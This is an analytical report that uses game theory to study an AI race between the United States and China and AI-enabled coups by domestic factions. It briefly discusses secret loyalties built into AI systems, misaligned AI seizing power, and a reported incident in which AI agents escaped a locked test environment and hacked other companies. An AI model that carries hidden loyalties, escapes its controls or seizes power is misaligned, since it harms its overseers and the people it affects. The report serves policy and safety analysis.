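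AI inspectors might also make states less afraid of what an inspection would reveal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that people cannot forget at will and may later leak what they saw. An AI inspector might report only whether a site was complying and then delete everything else, but both sides would first have to be convinced that nobody had tampered with the AI.

Developers could also build AI that refuses to help its own government disempower other countries. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a system should behave. A rival would have several reasons to doubt this guarantee. It would have to confirm that every powerful system had the restriction, including any secret ones. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the usual kinds of safety training. And an AI that refused to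 attack anyone might still do ordinary research that led to new weapons, which the government could then use without the AI's cooperation.

Weapons could be built with restrictions on their use. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. A more drastic mechanism would destroy or lock some of a country's most valuable assets if it struck first. *Demonstrating Restraint* presents these ideas as speculative and calls it very unlikely that the United States would give up so much sovereignty today. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* expresses hope for better lie detection, which could show whether leaders mean to keep a treaty when they sign it. This would help with dishonest leaders, but a treaty could still fail if honest ones changed their minds or left office.

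An AI trustworthy enough to police a superpower may arrive only shortly before one that can defeat a superpower, so the states might have very little time to use it. A system that can make a government keep its promises can also make it carry out its threats, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use".

### Leaders against citizens

So far this report has treated each state as a single player, but a victory that benefits a country's rulers can harm its citizens. Katzke and Futerman count concentrated power at home as a drawback of winning. It would be one for most Americans, but it might be the largest benefit of winning for the officials who ended up with the power.

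Suppose AI is fully controllable and the leaders of whichever state wins also entrench themselves at home. The leaders value this outcome at 10, while their citizens value it at −5, which is still better than permanent foreign rule at −8.

| | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 10 | 0 | 1 | −8 | Deadlock |
| Citizens | −5 | 0 | −6.5 | −8 | Stag hunt |

The citizens of both countries would want to hold back if they thought the other side was more than 23 per cent likely to do the same, but their leaders would race even if they were certain the other side would hold back. An observer who considered only what was good for each country would see a stag hunt, expect a little reassurance to solve it, and not understand why reassurance failed.

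Powell models how this happens in war. Two equally strong countries could fight over a prize, but fighting would destroy a fifth of it. Each would expect 40 per cent of the prize from war, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each between 40 and 60 per cent. In one country, however, the ruling faction gets 90 per cent of the national share while it holds power and 10 per cent when it doesn't. In peacetime it has an even chance of staying in power, so on average it receives half of its country's share.

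If victory would keep the faction in power for good, war is worth 36 per cent of the whole prize to it (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9). To do as well in peace, the faction would need its country to receive 72 per cent, but the rival will concede at most 60, so the countries go to war even though both would be better off without it. With these numbers, peaceful bargaining fails once victory raises the faction's chance of holding power from 50 per cent to more than about 81 per cent. Few victories have ever made a government that secure, but a victory won with an AI that made rebellion impossible might.

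This gives other countries an interest in how their rival governs itself. Leaders who still have to face elections, courts and a legislature after winning gain less from the victory, so their payoffs are closer to those of their citizens. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that Congress could tighten its control over the use of force and covert action, to reassure adversaries that an American president could not launch a surprise attack alone. Such laws would also make it harder for a president to use the winning system at home.

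### Two factions in one country

Rivals for control within a country face a similar choice, possibly sooner, because a faction can seize its own government without being able to defeat another country's. The main study of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). According to the summary published by Forethought, the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

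The study describes three ways AI could free plotters from depending on soldiers and civil servants. An institution's leaders could make its AI workforce loyal to themselves alone. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that other people trust. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

To see how this changes the game, take two factions, such as a president's inner circle and the heads of a leading AI company. Restraint means leaving the constitution in place, and racing means making a bid for permanent rule. The payoffs are illustrative:

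- Sharing power under the constitution is worth 5 to each faction.
- Permanent rule is worth 10.
- Permanent exclusion, or punishment after a failed bid, is worth −10.
- If only one faction makes a bid and fails, the other keeps its 5.
- If both make a bid, each wins half the time, and the struggle costs each of them 2.

The result depends on how likely a lone bid is to succeed.

| Chance that a lone bid succeeds | T | R | P | S | Game |
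|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −4 | 5 | −2 | 0.5 | Harmony |
| 60% | 2 | 5 | −2 | −4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 8 | 5 | −2 | −8.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |

When a lone bid has a 30 per cent chance of success, each faction does best to respect the constitution even if the other is plotting, because the plot will probably fail. Above about 47 per cent, a faction that suspects a plot has reason to plot too. Its trust threshold is 40 per cent when the chance of success is 60 per cent, and 78 per cent when the chance is 70. Above a 75 per cent chance, each faction would move even against a rival it trusted completely. Neither side's ambitions change between the first row and the last, but each needs fewer people to agree.

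If two simultaneous bids meant a civil war that reduced each side's payoff by 10 instead of 2, the game would change directly from harmony to chicken at 75 per cent. A faction that could convince the other that it would not back down might then take over without a fight.

Harsher punishment works badly against a bid that will probably succeed. At a 90 per cent chance of success, the payoff for failing would have to fall from −10 to below −40 before a faction preferred to share power with a rival that was holding back. Making success less likely works better. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier systems with several stakeholders, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. If such measures cut the chance of success from 90 to 40 per cent, they would restore harmony without changing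 what anyone wanted.

These measures are harder to adopt during a secretive international race. A government that fears a foreign rival may accept a greater risk of a plot by its own officials, and the officials who would gain from a plot may be the ones who assess the foreign threat.

A shared danger can still restrain plotters. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who attempts such a coup makes it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotter has to trust the AI and can't easily use other people to keep it in check. Suppose the AI keeps power in one out of five successful bids, and everyone then gets −10. At a 90 per cent chance of success, T falls from 8 to 4.4, just below the 5 for sharing power, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt with a threshold of 88 per cent. If engineers then made AI perfectly obedient, T would return to 8, and each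 faction would again do better to strike.

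## Races over time, from repeated choices to the last move

The states and factions in the games so far choose only once. Real rivals choose again with every budget and every new generation of models, so each can respond to what the other did last time. The prospect of a response can make restraint rational even in a prisoner's dilemma, but it is a weaker incentive if any round might be the last.

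### The threat of later rounds

Suppose two states repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, and after each round there is a probability δ of another. Both follow a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger, which is to hold back until the other side races and then to race for ever. A state that keeps to it gets R in every round, for an expected total of R / (1 − δ). A state that breaks it gets T once and P in every later round. Keeping to it is better when

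δ > (T − R) / (T − P).

With these payoffs, the chance of another round has to be above 50 per cent. If one round of racing alone were worth 100, the chance would have to be above 99 per cent.

The argument fails if both sides know which round is the last. They would race in that round because no punishment could follow. They would then race in the round before it too, because they would have no later cooperation to protect. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

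When players don't know when the game will end, the folk theorem applies. In the version that Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin published in 1986, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the others could limit it to. Permanent restraint is one such outcome, but repetition doesn't guarantee it, because racing in every round is also an equilibrium.

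In effect, repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt between two plans, grim trigger and racing from the start. With δ at 0.9, two states that follow grim trigger get 20 each, and two that race get 10 each. If only one races from the start, it gets 12 and the other gets 9. A state should choose grim trigger if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same.

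Lock-in changes this because a state that has already won can't be punished. Suppose a state that races alone in the first round has some chance of locking in its victory at once. If it succeeds, it gets a payoff of 3 in every round and its rival gets nothing. If it fails, both race from then on, and neither can lock in a victory while the other is racing.

| Chance that a lone racer locks in | R | T | P | S | Game | Trust threshold |
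|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 12 | 10 | 9 | Stag hunt | 11% |
| 30% | 20 | 17.4 | 10 | 6.3 | Stag hunt | 59% |
| 50% | 20 | 21 | 10 | 4.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | None is high enough |

The switch back to a prisoner's dilemma comes at about 44 per cent. More patience hardly helps, because a state that cares more about being punished later, as the folk theorem requires, also cares more about ruling later. In this example, no amount of patience can preserve restraint once a lone racer has a better than even chance of locking in.

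A round is more likely to be the last if a lead would endure. RAND has modelled a "decisive economic advantage" by comparing rival blocs on how advanced their AI is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware and capital they have built up. Under some conditions the blocs converge, but under others each advantage leads to further advantages until falling behind becomes "essentially permanent". Delaney describes a faster route, in which a small lead grows once AI automates AI research, and the leader then uses that lead to interfere with its rivals' projects. The rivals would lose the means to punish the leader well before it could conquer them. *Why AGI is not like climate change* contrasts this with climate agreements, where cooperation builds up over decades of small, reversible decisions.

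### Waiting for AGI to arrive

Abraham and colleagues argue that the standard repeated game is a poor model of AGI because AGI arrives only once. In their version, two countries choose in every round between the baseline and the accelerated pace. With probability *p*, AGI doesn't arrive in that round and the game continues. Otherwise AGI arrives, the countries get the payoffs of the one-shot model, and the game ends.

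In each round before AGI arrives, the countries also earn an interim return from ordinary progress in AI:

| A country's interim return | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | C | E |
| **It races** | F | D |

Take first a country that has to choose one pace and keep to it. Let *u* be its expected payoff when AGI arrives and *v* its interim return. The value of the whole game, *q*, satisfies

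q = (1 − p) × u + p × (v + q),

because the country either gets *u* now or gets *v* and faces the same game again. Solving this gives

q = u + p / (1 − p) × v.

The average number of rounds before AGI arrives is *p* / (1 − *p*), which is 9 when *p* is 0.9 and 1 when *p* is 0.5.

In the earlier example, where racing alone improved a country's prospects by 2.4 and created a shared cost of 1, the net gain from breaking a mutual restraint was 1.4. The country now also gets *F* instead of *C* while it waits. It keeps to restraint if

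C − F > 1.4 × (1 − p) / p.

| Chance that AGI does not arrive in a round | C − F must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 12.6 |

If AGI is probably a long way off, even a small regular reward for restraint adds up to more than the prize for coming first. But restraint has to bring some reward. A careful country might earn more than a hasty one if haste caused accidents that turned the public against AI. If faster development simply meant better products, *F* would be larger than *C* and the condition could never hold.

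Abraham and colleagues list a high *p* among the things that make cooperation easier, but this is true only if restraint has the better interim return. Suppose the shared cost is 4 instead of 1, so that a country would lose 1.6 by racing alone in the one-shot game, and suppose that racing alone earns 0.5 more in each waiting round. With *p* at 0.5, the extra earnings average 0.5 in total, which is less than the 1.6 loss, so the country holds back. With *p* at 0.9, they average 4.5, and the country races. The danger is no smaller, but it is likely to come later, which gives the country more rounds in which to collect the extra earnings.

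### When countries can retaliate

Countries that can see what happened in earlier rounds can use grim trigger. If one breaks the agreement, it races alone for a single round, and both race until AGI arrives. Writing "edge" for what racing alone adds to a country's prospects before the shared cost, which was 2.4 above, the paper's condition for keeping the agreement can be rearranged as

(1 − p) × edge + p × (F − C) < c + p² / (1 − p) × (C − D).

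The left side is the immediate gain from cheating. A country that cheats gains an advantage only if AGI arrives in that round, and otherwise earns *F* instead of *C*. The right side is what the country loses by cheating. After the agreement breaks down, AGI will eventually arrive in a race, so the country is certain to bear *c*. It also loses the difference between *C* and *D* in every later round before AGI arrives.

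As *p* approaches 0, AGI becomes certain to arrive in the current round, and the condition reduces to edge < *c*. This is the one-shot condition, under which restraint is stable only in a stag hunt. As *p* approaches 1, the last term grows without limit, so any advantage of *C* over *D* is enough to make restraint stable.

If all the interim returns are equal, the condition is (1 − *p*) × edge < *c*. With an edge of 2.4 and a cost of 1, grim trigger works whenever the chance of AGI arriving in a round is below 42 per cent, even though the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma and restraint earns nothing extra along the way. A bigger prize makes restraint much harder to sustain. If coming first were worth 100 more than coming second, instead of 8, the edge would be 30 and the chance of arrival would have to be below 3.3 per cent, which means an average wait of more than thirty rounds.

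A round here is the time a country takes to notice that its rival is cheating and to respond. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the agreement in the first example can survive five rounds of unnoticed cheating but not six. At a 40 per cent chance, it survives only if the rival responds after one round, so inspection matters more as AGI gets closer.

The model keeps *p* fixed, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. This makes restraint look more durable, partly because racing in the model does not bring AGI any closer. In the example with equal returns, cheating would be the better choice if it raised the chance of AGI arriving in that round from 10 per cent to more than 42 per cent.

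The second assumption is that AGI stays equally distant however long the countries wait, but its arrival may become more likely as knowledge accumulates. Suppose both countries in the example expect the chance of arrival to pass 42 per cent in 2030 and stay above it. Both will then race in 2030, and since nothing a country does in 2029 can prevent that, it has no reason to hold back in 2029 either. By backward induction, the same is true of every earlier year, so the agreement fails. Uncertainty about the date would slow this process, and a large enough interim reward for restraint, or a shared loss above the edge, would stop it.

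### The last move

According to real options theory, a branch of finance, an investor who can't undo a decision often does better to wait until some of the uncertainty has gone. Rivals may also hold back for a while before racing to invest. Tan's *The Suicide Region* (December 2025) asked why the United States and China were instead speeding up while acknowledging that AI could end in catastrophe. The revised version, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (May 2026), explains this with a preemption game, in which the first side to deploy AGI ends the contest.

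The system is worth *V*, and deploying it costs *I*. It is safe with probability π and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each side *K*. If it is safe, the side that did not deploy gets a share *m* of its value, which the paper expects to be close to zero. The payoffs are:

- Deploying first: (1 − m)πV − (1 − π)K − I
- Coming second: mπV − (1 − π)K

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*K*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever

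V > I / ((1 − 2m) × π).

The size of the disaster is nowhere in this condition. It does appear in the condition for deployment to be worthwhile in itself, which is

V > (I + (1 − π) × K) / ((1 − m) × π).

The "suicide region" lies between the two thresholds. In the earlier example, where the chance of safety was 90 per cent, *K* = 100, *I* = 1 and the loser got nothing, the region ran from 1.1 to 12.2.

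The region shrinks as safety research advances. The paper assumes that the chance of safety after τ years of research is 1 − e^(−λτ), so it rises quickly at first and then more slowly. If λ is 0.5:

| Years of safety research | Chance that the system is safe | States deploy for a prize above | Deployment is worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 2.5 | 157 |
| 4.6 | 90% | 1.1 | 12.2 |
| 9.2 | 99% | 1.0 | 2.0 |

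A state would gain a great deal by delaying deployment from the first year to the tenth if it were sure its rival would wait too. But in the model, it would deploy in the first year for any prize above 2.5.

The paper describes a game in continuous time in which the system's value fluctuates at random, but the thresholds depend only on the payoffs at the moment of deployment, as the paper acknowledges. The printed algebra contains two errors, neither of which affects the conclusions. The condition for the suicide region to exist still contains *V*, which should have dropped out, and the formula for the region's width subtracts the larger threshold from the smaller.

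### Liability and a shared prize

Because the disaster affects both sides equally, one remedy is a cost that only the side deploying has to bear. The paper imagines a regulator that makes a developer deposit money before deployment, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond. If the developer loses *J* in the event of disaster, and the loser of the race gets nothing, it deploys first only when

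V > (I + (1 − π) × J) / π.

The paper derives a "double liability rule", under which *J* should be twice *K*. In the example, a liability of 200 raises the threshold from 1.1 to 23.3, where the system's benefits cover both sides' expected losses. A liability of 100 would be enough to make a state wait until the benefits covered its own expected losses.

The paper acknowledges that no state or company could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe. But the deposit could be much smaller if forfeiture were certain. In the paper's text, the developer forfeits the deposit for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not disaster follows, but the formula charges it only when disaster occurs. Under the rule in the text, a deposit of 20 would have the same effect in the example as a liability of 200. It is still unclear who would collect the deposit from a superpower, and a state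 that saw a chance of permanent rule might be willing to lose it.

The other remedy is to give the loser a share of the prize, for instance through a windfall clause, a commitment made in advance to distribute part of the gains from AI. Small shares achieve little:

| Loser's share | States deploy for a prize above | Deployment is worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 12.2 |
| 25% | 2.2 | 16.3 |
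| 40% | 5.6 | 20.4 |
| 47.6% | 23.3 | 23.3 |

The suicide region disappears only when the split is almost equal, and the loser's share has to be closer to half when the disaster is larger. Combining the remedies works better. A liability of 50 alone would raise the first threshold to 6.7 and a quarter share alone would raise it to 2.2, but together they would raise it to 13.3.

The paper treats *m* as something a treaty can set, but a winner with a decisive advantage may be unable to bind itself to pay. Permanent political control is also harder to divide than profits.

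### Whether waiting makes disaster less likely

The cancellation depends on the premise that if one state waits, the other will deploy. This premise isn't stated in the payoffs, and the paper gives no payoff for the case in which neither state deploys.

To test the premise, let *g* be the chance that the rival deploys if this state waits, and suppose that both get 0 if nobody deploys. With nothing for the loser, deploying is better when

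V > (I + (1 − g) × (1 − π) × K) / π.

| Chance that the rival deploys if this state waits | States deploy for a prize above (K = 100) | The same, with K = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| 0% | 12.2 | 23.3 |

The size of the disaster cancels out completely only in the top row. With even a one-in-ten chance that the rival would wait, it starts to matter, and the prize a state would need before deploying doubles. The bottom row reproduces the paper's formula for a nuclear standoff. The paper contrasts AI with nuclear deterrence, but in this version the two formulas differ only in whether holding back can prevent the catastrophe.

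Fear of defeat can undo much of this. The calculation assumes that losing the race is no worse than a world without AGI. If a safe victory for the rival instead leaves the loser 10 worse off, the threshold at *g* = 50 per cent and *K* = 100 falls from 6.7 to 1.7. So a state that fears lock-in may deploy for a small prize even if it thinks its rival might well have waited.

The number of rivals also matters. If each of five rivals independently has a 30 per cent chance of deploying, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one will. The premise is therefore more believable when there are many rivals than in a contest between two states that control every serious project. A working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, which UChicago Harris (2026) summarised in June, suggests that incentives, market structure and public policy may determine whether developers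 put speed or safety first. If so, a government can influence *g*, at least for the companies it regulates.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* relaxes the premise itself when it considers verification. If inspectors could confirm that a rival was far from being able to deploy, the leader would have what the paper calls a monopolist interval. During that interval, it could stop worrying about preemption and wait until deployment was worthwhile in itself. In the table, this moves the leader from the top row to the bottom. The same inspectors would later tell the laggard that the leader was nearly ready, and the laggard might then deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing. Verification could therefore reduce the pressure to deploy early in the race but increase it near the end, which is why the paper proposes combining it with a shared prize.

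The premise also explains why the paper expects little effect from "warning shots", disasters serious enough to frighten governments but small enough to survive. They would raise the estimate of *K*, which cancels whatever its value. If each side believes its own system is safer, a warning shot could even speed up the race. However, if each state thinks there is an even chance that the other would wait, doubling the estimated cost raises the threshold from 6.7 to 12.2. A warning shot could also lower *g* by making governments more cautious and letting each see that the other had become more cautious.

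### Sabotage, wonder weapons and preemptive strikes

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, then adds complications one at a time. In the first version, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each side to sabotage the other. The threat of sabotage doesn't deter either side in this game, though supporters of MAIM hope it will make both hold back.

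Root then introduces destabilising "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI could produce, followed by repeated play and then preemptive strikes. Root finds that each addition strengthens the incentive to compete. Wonder weapons do so by raising the reward for getting ahead. The result for repetition is consistent with the folk theorem, which requires that the victim be able to retaliate in the future. If any round might produce a weapon that settles the contest, more rounds give a state more chances to lose everything because it held back.

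A state might also try to end the game with a preemptive strike. If it expects its rival to break through in the next round, it has a reason to attack in this one, and the rival, knowing this, has a reason to attack first. How much this matters depends on whether an attack could work. If Mazarr is right that it could not without nuclear weapons, a strike might start a war without settling the race.

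Only the final extension points towards cooperation. There, Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, and finds that these risks could create the conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation.

The opening example shows how a small risk can have this effect. Suppose each round of racing might cause a disaster that leaves both states with nothing from then on. A state that races alone gains 1 in the current round but risks losing everything in later rounds. If δ is 0.9, the future under mutual restraint is worth 18, so the state does better by holding back once the risk per round exceeds 5.6 per cent, even if its rival would never retaliate. If δ is 0.99, that future is worth 198 and the threshold falls to about 0.5 per cent. More patient states therefore have more reason to avoid a shared catastrophe, but they also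 have more reason to race if racing offers a chance of permanent rule.

### Taking the rival's racing as given

Apart from its interim returns, the model of Abraham and colleagues has the same structure as the preemption game, and a single rule covers both. With *g* again standing for the chance that the rival races, a state should race if

private gain from going first > (1 − g) × shared cost.

In the one-shot model, the private gain is the edge and the shared cost is *c*. In the preemption game, if the loser gets nothing, the private gain is π*V* − *I* and the shared cost is (1 − π)*K*. If the rival is certain to race, *g* is 1 and the shared cost drops out of both models. Only the preemption game assumes this certainty.

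Recent commentary is split in the same way. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. But a state can choose only its own restraint, and whether that is rational depends on *g*. Wagman (2026) states this condition in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that holding back is rational only for a state that is confident enough that the other side is constrained too. Wagman thinks shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide that confidence without trust.

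Repeated play makes *g* depend on what a state does. Under grim trigger, a state that holds back now makes its rival more likely to hold back later, while racing makes retaliation certain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* excludes this influence by starting at the final decision, when a state has no means left to retaliate. Both kinds of model could therefore be right about the same two states, the repeated game for the years when a response is still possible and the final-decision model for the last few months.

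This favours threats that a state can carry out early. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. Such a threat works only while both sides still have something to lose and the United States could credibly ease the pressure if China agreed.

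Distrust can make states race even if they would prefer mutual restraint, so their behaviour during a race doesn't show which model is right. To find out, a government would have to change its rival's expectations, for example with a reversible pause, and watch whether the rival slowed down. With a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, pausing for one round while the rival kept racing would lower the government's expected payoff by about 0.24 in the first example. With a 60 per cent chance, the same pause would lower it by about 1.4.

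## What governments and companies are doing and which game it fits

Neither Washington nor Beijing has tried such a pause, so the evidence about which game they are in has to come from their statements, their policies and the conduct of their companies. Most of that evidence fits more than one game.

### Why racing alone proves little

Two states that are both racing could be in a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock, or a stag hunt that has failed because neither trusts the other. In all three cases, an outsider would see the same data centres and hear the same warnings about falling behind.

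Suppose an observer starts out thinking a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt equally likely, and assumes that states in a prisoner's dilemma always race. How much the observer learns about the game from seeing a race then depends on how likely states would be to race in a stag hunt.

| Chance that states in a stag hunt would race | Observer's confidence in a prisoner's dilemma after seeing a race |
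|---|---|
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 53% |

The United States and China distrust each other so much that the bottom row probably fits them best. If so, seeing them race should hardly change the observer's mind about which game they are playing.

Restraint would be better evidence than racing of which game states are playing, because states in a one-off prisoner's dilemma race unless someone can punish them for it. But a state may also hold back because it lacks the resources to race or doesn't believe there is anything to win.

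The games differ most clearly in how a state reacts when it changes its mind about its rival.

| Game | If the rival seems likelier to hold back | If the rival seems likelier to race | If someone offers an enforced agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Keeps racing | Keeps racing | Accepts |
| Deadlock | Keeps racing | Keeps racing | Refuses |
| Stag hunt | Slows down | Speeds up | Accepts |
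| Chicken | Speeds up | Slows down | Accepts, unless it expects the rival to yield |
| Harmony | Holds back | Holds back | Accepts, but doesn't need it |

Repeated play makes the first two columns harder to tell apart, since a state in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may also slow down to keep cooperation going. A state that wants to look cooperative may claim to be in a stag hunt when it isn't, so its actions are better evidence than its statements.

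### Beliefs about catastrophe

A stag hunt or a game of chicken usually requires somebody to fear a shared disaster. In the United States, the people who express this fear most strongly are mostly not policymakers.

David Sacks, President Trump's leading AI adviser, has said that fear of AI "is becoming a panic" and that developers are responsible for making their technology safe (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and congressional Republicans have followed his lead (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). By contrast, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

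Many researchers and voters are also worried. In a 2023 survey that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Roussel and colleagues cite 2023 polls in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, and 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that it might cause human extinction.

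Roussel and colleagues also count government action as a sign of growing concern, including the Biden administration's October 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. But the next administration promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race. A government's estimate of the danger can evidently fall after an election even if the technology becomes more dangerous. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out domestic political contests, in which a party's need to stay in power may work against the country's long-term interest.

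Someone who thinks, as Sacks does, that the danger is small has little reason to prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, because a pause would mainly delay the benefits. American officials often justify racing by pointing to China, which suggests a prisoner's dilemma, but their views on safety fit deadlock better.

The balance of opinion may soon change. Stanton reports that Democrats, whose leaders have called for legislation on AI, will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. The White House could still resist, and a law to protect Americans from AI would not necessarily mean that its supporters wanted restraint between countries.

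### The prize and the gap

Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his administration's stated goal is "global AI dominance". Taken literally, these statements imply an enormous first-mover advantage. But the administration has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, and has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung infer that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

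The chip sales are hard to explain if a Chinese victory would mean permanent subjection, because a state in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or chicken would not normally help its rival to race. The simplest explanation is that American officials use "winning" to mean holding the larger share of a world market, and don't seriously expect AI-enabled lock-in. Another is that the companies that profit from exports have more influence over policy than the officials who fear China. In either case, policy doesn't follow from a single ranking of outcomes.

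Amodei takes lock-in more seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks China's cooperation on safety. This policy would slow China more than the United States. It may be a reasonable way to gain time, but China could see it as an offer to make the American lead permanent.

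The American lead may be narrow. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and policymakers fear ceding the frontier to China, whose open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is strongest when rivals are nearly level. Their model also allows for a cautious leader and a laggard that races to catch up, but this doesn't match official rhetoric, in which the United States talks of dominance and China says much less about superintelligence.

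Neither side can easily check how large the gap is. Rendall and his co-authors note that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that tests of what a system can do are imprecise. Companies sometimes reveal more than inspectors would find. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident gave Beijing some evidence of how capable OpenAI's systems were and how poorly the company controlled them, but not of whether Washington meant to turn such systems into a decisive advantage.

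### What China's conduct could mean

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They find less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and little evidence in China's public statements or behaviour that it is trying to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as saying that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, some of which may believe the story while others exaggerate the threat.

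The paper's finding is useful evidence against the claim that China is already racing, but the paper limits part of it to what China does in public, and a secret project would be designed to leave no public trace. The paper also cites an October 2025 NBC News report about Chinese talk of superintelligence. More importantly, the absence of a race leaves it as unclear which game fits as a race would.

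| If China has the payoffs of | Its present conduct means that | If the United States raced harder, China would |
|---|---|---|
| A prisoner's dilemma | It does not yet see the prize, or can't yet compete for it | Race as soon as it saw the prize and could compete |
| A stag hunt | It still thinks American restraint likely enough | Race too |
| Chicken | It expects the United States to race and has chosen to yield | Continue to yield |
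| Harmony | It sees no gain in racing | Continue to hold back |

Chicken is probably the least likely of these. A yielding state would presumably have accepted that its rival would get decisive AI first, and nothing in the evidence from Rendall et al. suggests that China has accepted this.

Rendall and his co-authors warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold, as it would in a stag hunt. But Aschenbrenner, who thinks the prize would tempt any government, also expects China to race once it recognizes what AI can do, and a great American effort might prompt that recognition. A Chinese response to American racing would therefore fit both theories. They differ on what China would do if it understood the prize and saw the United States hold back.

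The two governments have done little to find out. The heads of several American AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, and *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes the governments' response as "Washington and Beijing pass". The incident channel the two governments agreed on later that month is compatible with every game here, because even states determined to race want to avoid an accidental war.

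Rendall and his co-authors suggest sharing research on how to keep AI under control as a less demanding test of intentions. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, and during the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think sharing safety research would signal a wish to avoid a race. But the signal would be weak, since a state determined to win would also want its rival's AI to stay under control.

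### A proposal from Britain

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

In a stag hunt, disclosure and independent checks could give each side some of the evidence it needs to trust the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would help only if someone used the results to punish cheating. In chicken, a state might conclude from them that racing was more dangerous than it had thought, though a state determined to make its rival yield would have a reason to stay out of the compact. If the rivals were already in harmony, the compact would mostly record what they already planned to do.

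British support for a compact doesn't show which game describes the United States and China. Britain has little prospect of winning a race for decisive AI, so it would give up less by holding back than either of them would. The compact also addresses only one of the two dangers, that humans lose control of AI. It doesn't address the danger that a government could keep its AI under perfect human control and use it to rule everyone else.

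### What AI companies say they would do

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown but were not yet asking for one. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, likewise describes a request for tools to use if a slowdown becomes necessary. A count that thezvi reproduces, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, put the signatories at about 10 per cent of employees at Anthropic, 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google DeepMind. Amodei signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

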